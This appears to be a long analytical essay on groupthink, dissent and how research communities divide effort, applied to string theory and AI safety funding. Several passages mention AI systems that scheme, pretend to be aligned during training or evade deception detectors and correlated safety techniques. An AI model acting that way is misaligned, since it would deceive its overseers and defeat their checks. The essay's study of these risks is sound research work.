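| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his two main secretaries held quite different assumptions about the plan without realising it |
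| "Mindguards" who keep out bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections any further |

Janis thought members of groups prone to groupthink mostly come to believe in the plan, rather than keeping quiet for fear of punishment. Schlesinger doesn't fit this very well, since he disagreed throughout.

### How the theory has fared

In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998), Turner and Pratkanis count fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink, although textbooks in half a dozen disciplines already covered the theory. They conclude that researchers rarely find the full pattern, that few experiments produce the bad decisions the theory predicts, and that no study supports the whole causal sequence.

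Of the proposed causes of groupthink, cohesion has the weakest support. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies, in which experimenters made groups cohesive by, for example, putting friends together or telling members that they were compatible. Cohesion had little or no effect on the symptoms of groupthink, and in three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. This may be because people find it easier to disagree with friends. Janis himself noted that people who feel accepted have less reason to fear speaking out.

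In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues gave some groups a shared label and warned some that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did poorly. Groups with both the label and the threat made bad decisions, as Janis would predict, but so did groups with neither. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for failing, which suggests that trying to protect the group's image contributed to the bad decisions.

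The evidence on leaders is better. Esser found four experiments in which groups with directive or power-seeking leaders shared less information or considered fewer solutions, and a fifth with mixed results. In one, groups whose leader announced a solution early tended to adopt it, but their members privately agreed with the group's solution less than members of other groups did with theirs. But Turner and Pratkanis point out that leaders who restricted discussion did not measurably worsen the final decisions.

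The most ambitious experiment, by Won-Woo Park in 2000, tested 23 of the theory's predicted relationships. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) reports that two held and seven were significant in the opposite direction. By chance alone, about one of 23 tests would be significant at the usual threshold. According to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011), Park's participants were 64 groups of four students in a 50-minute role play with nothing at stake. The experiment was therefore unlikely to reproduce the stress of planning an invasion.

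Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tried to compare historical cases, which have real stakes, more systematically. According to Esser, they took ten political decisions and used a standard set of descriptions to record how historians and other writers said each group had behaved. They then compared the results with an ideal pattern of groupthink and one of careful decision-making. All seven of Janis's own cases came out as he had classified them. Of three others he had suspected of groupthink, Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted the pattern, but two American rescue missions did not. A statistical model of the ten cases linked faulty structure and procedure strongly to agreement-seeking, but cohesion and stressful circumstances only weakly. Ten cases are very few for such a model, and the historians and other writers may have judged the groups more harshly because they knew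 the plans had failed.

Later archival work weakens even the Bay of Pigs example. In 1998, Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents and participants' memoirs. He concluded that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political losses they risked, and that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics. In *Ships in the Night*, Gleijeses drew on declassified papers and interviews and blamed much of the failure on a misunderstanding. The CIA expected Kennedy to send American forces if the landing went wrong, while the White House thought the exiles could retreat and fight on as guerrillas.

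Robert Baron went further in a 2005 review, arguing that the symptoms are real but ordinary. In his account, people suppress doubts, overrate their own side and polarise in all sorts of groups, including those that are neither in crisis nor especially close-knit. If so, finding the symptoms in a group reveals little, because successful groups would have them too. Rose lists a study of the 1990–91 Gulf crisis that found evidence of groupthink before a decision that turned out well.

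The evidence therefore supports a few separate links rather than a syndrome. Leaders who announce their preference early narrow the discussion. Methodical procedures seem to help. Esser describes the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, which met most of Janis's conditions but worked through the evidence methodically and showed no symptoms. A study of American decisions in 19 international crises found that those with more procedural defects had worse outcomes, although Janis co-wrote it. *The Effects of Rudeness on NICU Medical Teams* suggests dropping the idea of a single condition and examining a group's composition and procedures separately.

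Similarity between members is the groupthink condition that matters most for an argument about diversity. McCauley (1989) found it among the best predictors of groupthink, along with insulation and a leader who promotes a preferred option, but examined only eight decisions. None of the laboratory studies Esser reviewed tested similarity. Groupthink research therefore gives little direct support to the claim that a more varied group would have avoided these mistakes.

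### Hidden profiles, conformity and polarisation

Experiments called hidden profiles have much more consistent results. The researchers give each member part of the evidence, so that the best option is clear only to someone who has all of it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes one with three judges and two job candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 6 points for, 3 against | 3 for, 6 against |
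| What each judge knows | 2 for, 3 against | 3 for, 2 against |
| What all three judges know | 0 for, 3 against | 3 for, 0 against |

Candidate A is clearly better, but every judge starts out preferring B. If the judges talk mainly about what they all know, B looks even better to them, and they finish more confident in the wrong choice.

Groups usually focus on information their members already share. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that Lu and colleagues combined 65 hidden-profile studies, in which the evidence is divided among group members, and found that these groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full evidence. They also found that groups mentioned more of the shared information than of the unshared, by about two standard deviations.

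Groups tend to discuss facts that everyone knows partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person in a group of three has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). In a group of six, a fact that everyone knows comes up 88 per cent of the time. This can happen even when no one is afraid to speak. It can also happen in a varied group, whose members may each know more that nobody else does. In Gleijeses's account of the Bay of Pigs, the CIA and the White House similarly each knew something that the other needed to hear.

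Conformity is another well-established mechanism. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often if even one actor gave the right answer. Macmillan's *14.2 Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions* attributes some conformity to the wish for approval, which psychologists call normative influence. People may also conform because they think the others know better. That is sometimes reasonable, which is one reason agreement is hard to interpret. Aldag adds an older idea, pluralistic ignorance, in which each doubter keeps quiet because they believe they are the only one.

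In group polarisation, people who lean the same way become more extreme after talking to each other. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) found that French students who mildly approved of Charles de Gaulle approved of him more after a discussion, and that students who viewed Americans mildly unfavourably came to view them more unfavourably. Raven's *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes a similar process for the Bay of Pigs and Watergate, in which a "runaway norm" pushes a group to greater and greater extremes.

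Polarisation is sometimes justified. If three people each have separate evidence that makes a hypothesis 60 per cent likely, and none had a view beforehand, pooling their evidence should take all three to about 77 per cent. But if they all got the 60 per cent from the same article, they should stay at 60 per cent.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Janis's own remedies, which Rose lists, include leaders who hold back their views, parallel groups working on the same question, outside experts, a devil's advocate at every meeting, and a second meeting before a decision becomes final. Hardly anyone has tested these as cures for groupthink. The most studied is the devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group.

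Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really disagreed prompted more and better solutions than assigned devil's advocates did. This is probably because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. Colleagues can admire the advocate's arguments without changing their minds, and the advocate has no reason to keep arguing after losing.

Real dissent also helps with hidden profiles. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a choice between four job candidates. When all three members started out preferring the same wrong candidate, they almost never found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did better even if every member initially preferred a wrong candidate, presumably because explaining themselves brought out more of the evidence. They did better still if one member already favoured the right candidate.

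Collecting private judgements before discussion, as a forecasting group might, is easier than finding a dissenter, but on its own it would fail on a hidden profile. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three jurors who all know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, while each also knows a different piece that points to innocence. In a private vote they would choose guilty 3–0, although their combined evidence favours innocence 3–2. Group members therefore need to write down their evidence as well as their conclusions, then discuss the items that appear on only one list.

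A research group choosing a project might do this in half an hour. Everyone sends in a ranking with reasons, the person whose ranking differs most from the others speaks first, and the leader speaks last. If the rankings are identical, an assigned critic is a reasonable fallback, but an outsider who actually disagrees would be better, if the group can find one who knows the subject.

### The case of string theory

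The physicist Lee Smolin applied Janis's idea to a whole field in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006). String theory describes elementary particles as vibrating strings, and its supporters hope it will unify gravity with the other forces. By then it had attracted many of the most talented people in fundamental physics for two decades without producing a confirmed prediction of its own. Smolin, who had worked on both string theory and a rival approach, described a community with great confidence, uniform views, a strong group identity, a sharp boundary with outsiders and little interest in their work.

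String theory was attractive partly because its calculations were supposed never to give infinite answers. Smolin found that many string theorists believed somebody had proved this in general, although the proofs covered only part of the problem. A belief like that can spread through a field without any pressure to agree, because each person assumes that someone else has checked it.

Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, replied in 2007 that physicists had chosen string theory on its scientific merits. It had reproduced a formula for the entropy of certain black holes, which physicists had previously derived by a different method. It had also revealed an unexpected equivalence between some theories of gravity and some theories of particles. Physicists outside the field then used that equivalence to study very hot nuclear matter. Their use of it is good evidence that more than mutual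 admiration keeps the field going. It shows that the mathematics is useful, but it does not establish that string theory correctly describes the universe.

The two sides also disagree about what the weaker results of string theory's rivals show. Defenders say physicists crowded into string theory because no rival had achieved as much. Critics answer that the rivals achieved less because they had few people and few jobs. Total results can't settle this, since they depend on how many people worked on each approach. Comparing results per researcher would be fairer, though still imperfect if the most able students had gone into string theory.

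### The charge against AI safety

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar case against AI safety. Many of the field's organisations depend on a small circle of funders with ties to effective altruism, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area are often friends, partners or former colleagues. Much of their work appears on the forum LessWrong or as preprints, without formal peer review. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

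The essay argues that in such a setting "groupthink may be mistaken for truth", and that a few ideas can dominate. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal computations do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this field misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. Such duplication is a specific harm of insularity that can be checked, and it can happen without anyone suppressing doubts.

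Transformer also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. The paper compares research on scheming to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, when researchers read too much into what their animals did. Most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected powerful AI soon, so they may over-interpret the evidence. Other researchers could test this by giving the same transcripts to people inside and outside the community, without naming the model or the authors, and comparing how often each group sees scheming.

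Some of the criticism comes from within effective altruism. One complaint is that newcomers must absorb the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom before established researchers take them seriously, and so may inherit any mistakes in those ideas. For example, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in the movement, found that several classic arguments for a sudden leap in AI failed to distinguish a jump to human-level AI from a jump from there to superintelligence. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the wider study of existential risk for its narrow methods and values. Cremer later wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding.

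Defenders of the community have several replies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Academic peer review in computer science is working badly anyway, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots. Defenders also point out that well-known researchers such as Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano accept only part of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued, and that every science expects newcomers to learn the basics. The community did not entirely choose its isolation, since until recently most academics dismissed its concerns as "very fringe", in Krueger's words.

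These replies explain why the field became insular, but they don't show that insularity is harmless. Researchers can post a preprint quickly and still send it to a hostile reader. The reply about disagreement is stronger, because Hendrycks and Christiano are insiders. But people who disagree about many things can still share an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

Critics also use "groupthink" loosely. Aldag quotes Janis as requiring practically all the symptoms, along with the prior conditions and the defects in decision-making. Nobody has shown this for AI safety or for string theory. The charge against AI safety mostly concerns insulation and similarity, which have some support from historical cases and almost none from experiments. A more useful question is whether members' errors are correlated and why. *Making better decisions in groups* gives two possible causes: people may be too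 similar to begin with, or they may adapt to one another by talking. Recruiting different people would help with the first, while collecting opinions before people talk would be an easier way to address the second.

### Groupthink or justified agreement

Close ties alone do not prove groupthink. All eight groups in McCauley's study were cohesive, including the two that decided well, so cohesion did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Weak ties also have drawbacks. In an experiment reported in *Keeping up appearances*, people who did not identify with their group withheld an average of 1.32 important facts that only they knew, compared with 0.75 for people who did. The experiment had only about 55 participants, but its result is consistent with the finding that cohesive groups often censor themselves less. Close colleagues, like forecasters, may also agree because they are right.

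Better evidence would come from how a community treats disagreement, including whether it seeks dissent and then answers it. In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI risk. The two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon and an essay attacking a common argument for a sudden and dangerous leap in AI abilities. The contest counts against groupthink, but inviting criticism is not enough. Kennedy's group invited Senator Fulbright to speak and then ignored him, so the better measure is whether the funder changed any grants afterwards.

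Private views should also match public ones. An outside organisation could survey researchers anonymously about their field's main assumptions, ask what they think their colleagues believe, and compare the answers with what the same researchers say under their own names. A large gap would suggest that people are hiding their doubts. The warnings Cremer described are a sign of such a gap, but one episode can't show how common it is. A match wouldn't rule out groupthink either, since McCauley judged that in four of his six groupthink cases the members privately believed in what they were doing.

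A community of sincere believers has to be judged partly by how it responds to failed predictions. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has effectively pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, which suggests that at least some researchers in the field can abandon a favoured approach. String theory is harder to judge this way. Many of its supporters hoped that the Large Hadron Collider would find a class of particles that fits naturally with the theory, and it has found none. But the theory never specified how heavy those particles should be, so its supporters could reasonably carry on. A field can't be judged by this test if it makes no predictions that could fail. Researchers could make the test possible by writing down in advance what result would lead them to stop.

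Finally, if critics can get funds only by softening their criticism, a funder will hear agreement whatever they think. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the essay criticising Coefficient Giving's own circle. This counts in its favour, but publishing an essay takes much less money than running a rival research programme for five years. To check for this problem, a funder could have outsiders score its past applications for quality without seeing the decisions, then compare success rates between equally good applicants who accept its main assumptions and those who reject them.

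A critic who correctly predicts that a research community's approach will fail may still be wrong to blame groupthink. Suppose half of all research communities suffer from groupthink, and that their main approach fails 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for healthy communities working on equally hard problems. When an approach fails, the probability that its community had groupthink rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If string theory never succeeds, Smolin's warning will have been correct, but physicists might have made the same bet after an open debate. The same caution applies to the academics who dismissed AI safety. AI has since progressed much faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the small community that worried about it early look perceptive, but this doesn't show that the academics were afraid to disagree with one another. Many of them may have looked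 at the evidence available at the time and drawn the wrong conclusion.

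## How a research community divides its effort

Researchers can crowd into one approach without groupthink, because each picks the approach most likely to work. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a sensible choice for each researcher can be bad for the community. One example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents, and most geologists rejected the idea. A few, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which geologists later accepted. Kitcher argues that geology was better off because someone persisted, even if the evidence at the time didn't justify du Toit in doing so.

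### Kitcher's chemists

In Kitcher's model, a community of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to succeed. In the simpler version, n people using a method find the answer with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method will work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

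Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. A chemist working alone would have a 9.1 per cent chance of success with crystallography and a 5.4 per cent chance with model-building, so all 20 choose crystallography. But the twentieth crystallographer raises the community's chance by only 0.2 percentage points, while the first model-builder would raise it by 5.4.

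| How the chemists choose | Crystallography | Model-building | Community's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the likelier method | 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| Each tries to win a prize | 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| Best possible split | 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

In the second row, whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. When all 20 chemists use crystallography, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning. The first to switch to building models would have a 5.4 per cent chance. Chemists keep switching until six are building models, at which point nobody can gain by changing method. A community of chemists who care only about fame therefore does much better than one whose members care only about using the best method.

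Splitting up makes sense when the community is large, when extra people quickly raise a method's chance of success, and when the methods are about equally promising. With the numbers above, three chemists should all use crystallography, but in a group of four, one should build models.

Competition can also fail if a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose each method follows the S-shaped curve in Kitcher's second version, achieving little with the first few people and reaching its full promise with seven. If one of 20 chemists switched to building models alone, their chance of the prize would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent, so nobody switches. If two switched together, each would have a 3.0 per cent chance. Others would then follow until seven were building models, and the community's chance of success would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can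 be useful because they can move several people at once.

### Credit for being first

Under science's priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit for it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains the rule as a way of allocating researchers among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same molecule's structure adds little social benefit, so the rule roughly matches credit to benefit. Researchers joining a crowded programme must consider how many colleagues might make the discovery before them, which makes less crowded programmes more attractive.

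The argument is weaker where a second success is valuable. If one team reports that a monitoring method catches deceptive AI systems, a company about to rely on it would benefit greatly if an independent team reached the same result, but the priority rule gives that second team little reason to try.

Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, raise a different objection, based on how news spreads through a community. Scientists credit whoever they believe was first, which may depend on whose work they have heard about. Suppose few people follow the work of a lone model-builder in the example, who would therefore get the credit for a success less than 45 per cent of the time. The model-builder's chance of the prize would then fall below 2.5 per cent, and it would be better to stay with the crystallographers.

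### How early bad luck spreads

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. Real researchers have to find out by trying, and they stop learning about a method once everyone abandons it. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, simulated this problem. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one:

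1. The old drug works half the time, and everyone knows this. The new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new drug is better. Those above 50 per cent prescribe it and the others prescribe the old one.
3. Each doctor treats 1,000 patients, then sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
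4. All the doctors update their confidence by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and choose again.

The drugs differ so little that in about 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients, the new drug looks worse than the old one. Suppose a doctor who is 52 per cent confident in the new drug sees it work for only 485 of 1,000 patients. The doctor's confidence falls to 49 per cent, and they return to the old drug. Anyone else who sees this batch and was less than 53 per cent confident does the same. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to give up the better drug, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors form a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results, some will probably miss the bad news and keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that sparsely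 connected groups were slower to agree but more likely to end up with the better option.

Zollman's later version of the model, from 2010, gave the same result when researchers could hold a wider range of beliefs about each option. Stubbornness also helped, because researchers with strong initial beliefs didn't abandon an option after a few bad results. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs temporary diversity, which lasts long enough for researchers to test the options properly but not so long that they can't settle the question.

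Zollman's historical example of harm from too much communication was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and researchers largely abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that they do, and won a Nobel Prize for it. Researchers who have since analysed the medical literature dispute Zollman's example, and argue that others may be hard to find.

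### How much communication is too much

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model under a much wider range of conditions. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was larger when researchers collected less data per round and smaller when there were more researchers. Limited communication therefore helps only when the options are hard to tell apart, whether because the community is small, the data are scarce or the difference is slight.

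Limiting communication between researchers also makes them take far longer to settle on an option. In groups of 100, fully connected researchers settled on the better option 99.12 per cent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. Researchers connected in a ring always settled on the better option, but needed 1,977 rounds. A community using a ring would therefore take about a hundred times as long to avoid a mistake that a fully connected one would make less than 1 per cent of the time.

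Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies. Researchers could keep testing an option that looks slightly worse, or require more data before rejecting it, while still sharing everything they find. In another model they examined, researchers sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. The ring did better than the fully connected group when researchers did this 5 per cent of the time, but worse when they did it 35 per cent of the time.

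Evidence from people is limited but points the same way. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, review research on networks of people and of AI agents. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems, where good solutions spread quickly, while sparser groups do better on problems with many local optima. A densely connected group does better if its members follow the majority than if they all copy the best performer, because copying the best performer makes everyone converge too fast. Networks that become denser over time can outperform any fixed arrangement, since people first explore separately and then pool what they have found. A research programme could copy this by giving several teams six months to work apart before they compare results.

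### Explorers and followers

Another way to spread people out is to have some seek new approaches and others build on them. In 2009, Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon simulated scientists moving over a landscape of research approaches, some more significant than others. "Followers" moved toward what others had already discovered, while "mavericks" avoided it. Communities of followers did worse than communities of scientists who ignored one another, and the results suggested that everyone should be a maverick.

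That conclusion has not held up. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson identified errors behind it and argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that the model had given no good reason to mix strategies. In *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) traced the problem to implausible modelling choices and built an alternative model in which communities did gain from having both explorers and followers, though not under all conditions. It is therefore still reasonable to think that explorers find promising areas for others to develop, but the 2009 simulation is poor evidence that a field needs more researchers who deliberately seek novelty.

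### Scientists with different standards

All these models assume that researchers with the same evidence would agree on which approach is best. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, dropped that assumption. In their example, climate modellers who want to predict global averages may reasonably rate the same model differently from those who want to predict regional change.

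In Michelini and Osorio's main simulation, 30 scientists search among approaches made up of ten yes-or-no choices. Each scientist changes one choice at a time, keeps the change if it improves the approach by their own standards, and then looks at what colleagues have found. Michelini and Osorio varied how often scientists disagreed about the value of a choice, and measured success by how satisfied each scientist was with the approach they ended up with.

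Scientists with identical standards did better when connected in a ring, much as in Zollman's model. Scientists with different standards did best when everyone was connected and shared every approach they had tried, including those they had rejected, because an approach that one scientist rejects may be what another needs. With full sharing, the mixed community outperformed the uniform one once scientists disagreed about roughly 30 per cent of the components. The mixed community was behind for the first 30 to 40 of the 150 steps because it took longer to settle.

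One AI safety researcher might want a deception detector that misses almost nothing, while another wants one that uses little enough compute to run on every conversation. The second may discard a slow, thorough method that the first would want. But researchers get little recognition for reporting what they have rejected, so Michelini and Osorio suggest rewarding people for contributing to others' successes.

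Mixing researchers who hold two different standards of success helps only if both standards are legitimate. When Michelini and Osorio treated one scientist's standard as correct and judged everyone by it, mixed communities never did better than uniform ones. The question of whether a particular safeguard will stop a model from escaping control has a right answer, so having researchers who apply different standards to it is no advantage in itself.

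### Variety without diverse people

Kitcher's chemists have the same skills and beliefs, yet competition for a prize divides them between two methods. Zollman's researchers all reason the same way and differ only in their initial beliefs and in whose results they see. *Better than best* reports simulations in which people who copied any solution better than their own could outperform people who always copied the best one available. The first group keeps more solutions in use, even though all its members follow the same rule.

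A field may therefore be able to cover more approaches without recruiting people who think differently, by changing who gets credit or paying some of its existing researchers to work on a neglected approach. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and these researchers can reasonably spend two years on a method they expect to fail if enough colleagues are already working on the favourite.

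Models of how incentives divide researchers among approaches assume that everyone already knows about the approaches and can work on them. Incentives can't move researchers to a method that nobody in the community has thought of or has the training to use. The argument for recruiting different people is strongest in these cases. Before relying on it, an organisation should check whether the approaches it lacks are unknown to its staff or merely unrewarding.

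### A small field that shares its work quickly

AI safety has some of the features that make Zollman's problem more likely. The field is small, many of its experiments are hard to interpret, and researchers post results as preprints or on forums where most of their colleagues will see them. If every other team followed Google DeepMind's partial retreat from interpretability because of the same few disappointing experiments, nobody would produce the evidence that could show they had stopped too early.

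Sharing less would be a poor remedy because it can delay agreement for a long time, and AI systems change quickly. It would be better for a few teams to decide in advance how long they will continue, and to publish everything in the meantime, including failures.

A research community with few employers can still divide its effort well if those employers decide separately. Suppose Kitcher's 20 chemists work for four laboratories of five people each, and each laboratory moves as a unit. If the laboratories compete for the prize, one of them will switch to model-building, and the community's chance of success will be 66.5 per cent, almost as high as when individuals choose. If all four follow the same funder's opinion about which method is best, the chance will be 49.1 per cent.

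Informal reputation is a more serious problem. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer, so the prize goes to someone who has solved the problem. In much of AI safety, nobody can yet tell whether an answer is correct, and a young researcher's reputation may depend on whether respected colleagues find the work promising. If those colleagues favour one approach, joining it brings credit whether or not it works, and the incentive to try a less popular approach disappears. A field could partly restore that incentive by giving credit for results that can be checked, such as finding a flaw in a widely used safety test.

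### Whether every dissenting view deserves a share

In Kitcher's model, a researcher should work on an approach if they would add more to the community's chance of success there than anywhere else. An unpopular approach can meet this condition, but being unpopular isn't enough. If 20 chemists are using crystallography and its maximum chance of success is 50 per cent, moving one of them to a rival method is worthwhile only if the rival's maximum is above about 1 per cent. In a smaller community, the rival would have to be more promising to justify the move.

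The philosopher Helen Longino holds that scientific communities must cultivate dissenting voices as well as tolerate them. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, points out that this seems to require cultivating racist and sexist scientists too. Longino's defenders usually reply that dissenters must also respond to criticism, and that race scientists have failed to. Hicks answers that this failure is hard to establish, since race scientists can dispute any measure of it, and that the reply misses the main objection, which is moral.

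Both points apply to a research field deciding which dissenters to support. The field can fairly require dissenters to respond to criticism, provided that it requires the same of the majority. But a project that meets this condition and is original can still be unacceptable. Even if nobody else were training a model to design dangerous pathogens in order to study misuse, a funder could reasonably refuse to support that work on safety grounds alone.

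Dissenters who get support should stay in close contact with the people they disagree with. In Zollman's simulations, stubborn researchers were useful when they could see everyone's results, because enough evidence eventually changed their minds.

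## Spreading funds across approaches and risks

A funder can pay more people to work on a neglected approach, and can also move money between risks, for instance from preventing loss of control to preventing AI-assisted bioterrorism. These decisions follow different logic. If ten groups look for a way to detect deception in AI systems, one success may be enough. But a neglected kind of AI catastrophe can still happen even if the field prevents nine others.

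In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) made an early case for spreading money across approaches that rest on different assumptions about what advanced AI would be like. Researchers who expect future systems to resemble current ones can experiment on current ones. Those who don't can derive safety properties from first principles or look for safer designs. Krakovna thought that even controversial research was useful if it relied on reasonable assumptions that nobody else was exploring, and gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work as an example. This is a reason to fund work on each assumption, but the amount should also depend on how likely the assumption is to be true and how quickly extra money stops helping.

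### Dividing researchers between two approaches

Suppose a funder can pay 100 researchers to work on a risk, and there are two approaches to it, at most one of which is sound. Approach A is sound with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3. If n researchers work on the sound approach, they succeed with probability 1 − e^(−n/50), the kind of curve Kitcher used for the chemists.

- With everyone on A, the chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 0.52.
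- With 67 on A and 33 on B, it is 0.6 × (1 − e^(−67/50)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−33/50)) = 0.59.

No other division does better, because at this point one more researcher would add the same amount to either approach.

Now suppose B needs 20 people to get started, perhaps to build software and train newcomers, while A is already running. Only 13 of the 33 people on B then contribute to its chance of success, and the total falls to 0.51. Moving more people to B raises the total to 0.52, the same as putting everyone on A, so splitting no longer helps. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

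| Change to the example | Best division (A/B) | Chance of success | Chance with everyone on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67/33 | 58.8% | 51.9% |
| B needs 20 people to get started | 57/43 or 100/0 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| B needs 20 people, but there are 200 researchers | 107/93 | 76.0% | 58.9% |
| There are only 30 researchers | 30/0 | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Progress takes four times as many people | 100/0 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
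| B is sound with probability 0.05 | 100/0 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| A and B are sound or unsound independently | 81/19 | 53.0% | 51.9% |
| B is sound only if A is | 100/0 | 51.9% | 51.9% |

As with Kitcher's chemists, it is better for everyone to work on one approach when the field is small, progress is slow or B is unlikely to be sound. With 100 researchers, B should get some of them only if its chance of being sound is above about 8 per cent (0.6 × e^(−2)). Needing 20 people to start an approach matters less in a large field, because they are a smaller share of it.

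The benefit of splitting funds also depends on how the approaches are related. In the original example, B is a perfect hedge, because A and B can't both be sound. If their chances are independent, splitting adds only about one percentage point. If B can work only when A does, perhaps because both depend on the same property of neural networks, splitting adds nothing.

Some areas of AI safety seem to have high start-up costs. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 105 technical research areas from 53 specialists, covering each area's importance and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for progress. Seven other areas, most of them in security, showed a similar pattern. Small grants to each of these areas might achieve little in any of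 them, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years.

### Techniques that fail together

AI companies often combine several imperfect safety techniques in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent. As Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, the ten would be no safer than one if they always failed together.

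The truth probably lies between these extremes. Suppose that 5 per cent of the time, some shared condition defeats all ten techniques, such as a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, and that their failures are otherwise independent. If one technique alone fails 10 per cent of the time, two fail together 5.3 per cent of the time and all ten 5.0 per cent, so the last eight add almost no protection. Adding an eleventh technique that fails 30 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut the chance that every technique fails to 1.5 per cent. Dung and Mai similarly recommend that researchers often prioritise techniques that fail in different circumstances from the leading ones, even if they are less reliable individually.

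A comparison of seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them found that three had almost the same weaknesses. These were training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, all of which fit easily into current practice. Two others, debate and representation engineering, complemented each other. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which alters the internal patterns linked to traits such as dishonesty, might fail against such a model but avoids most of debate's weaknesses.

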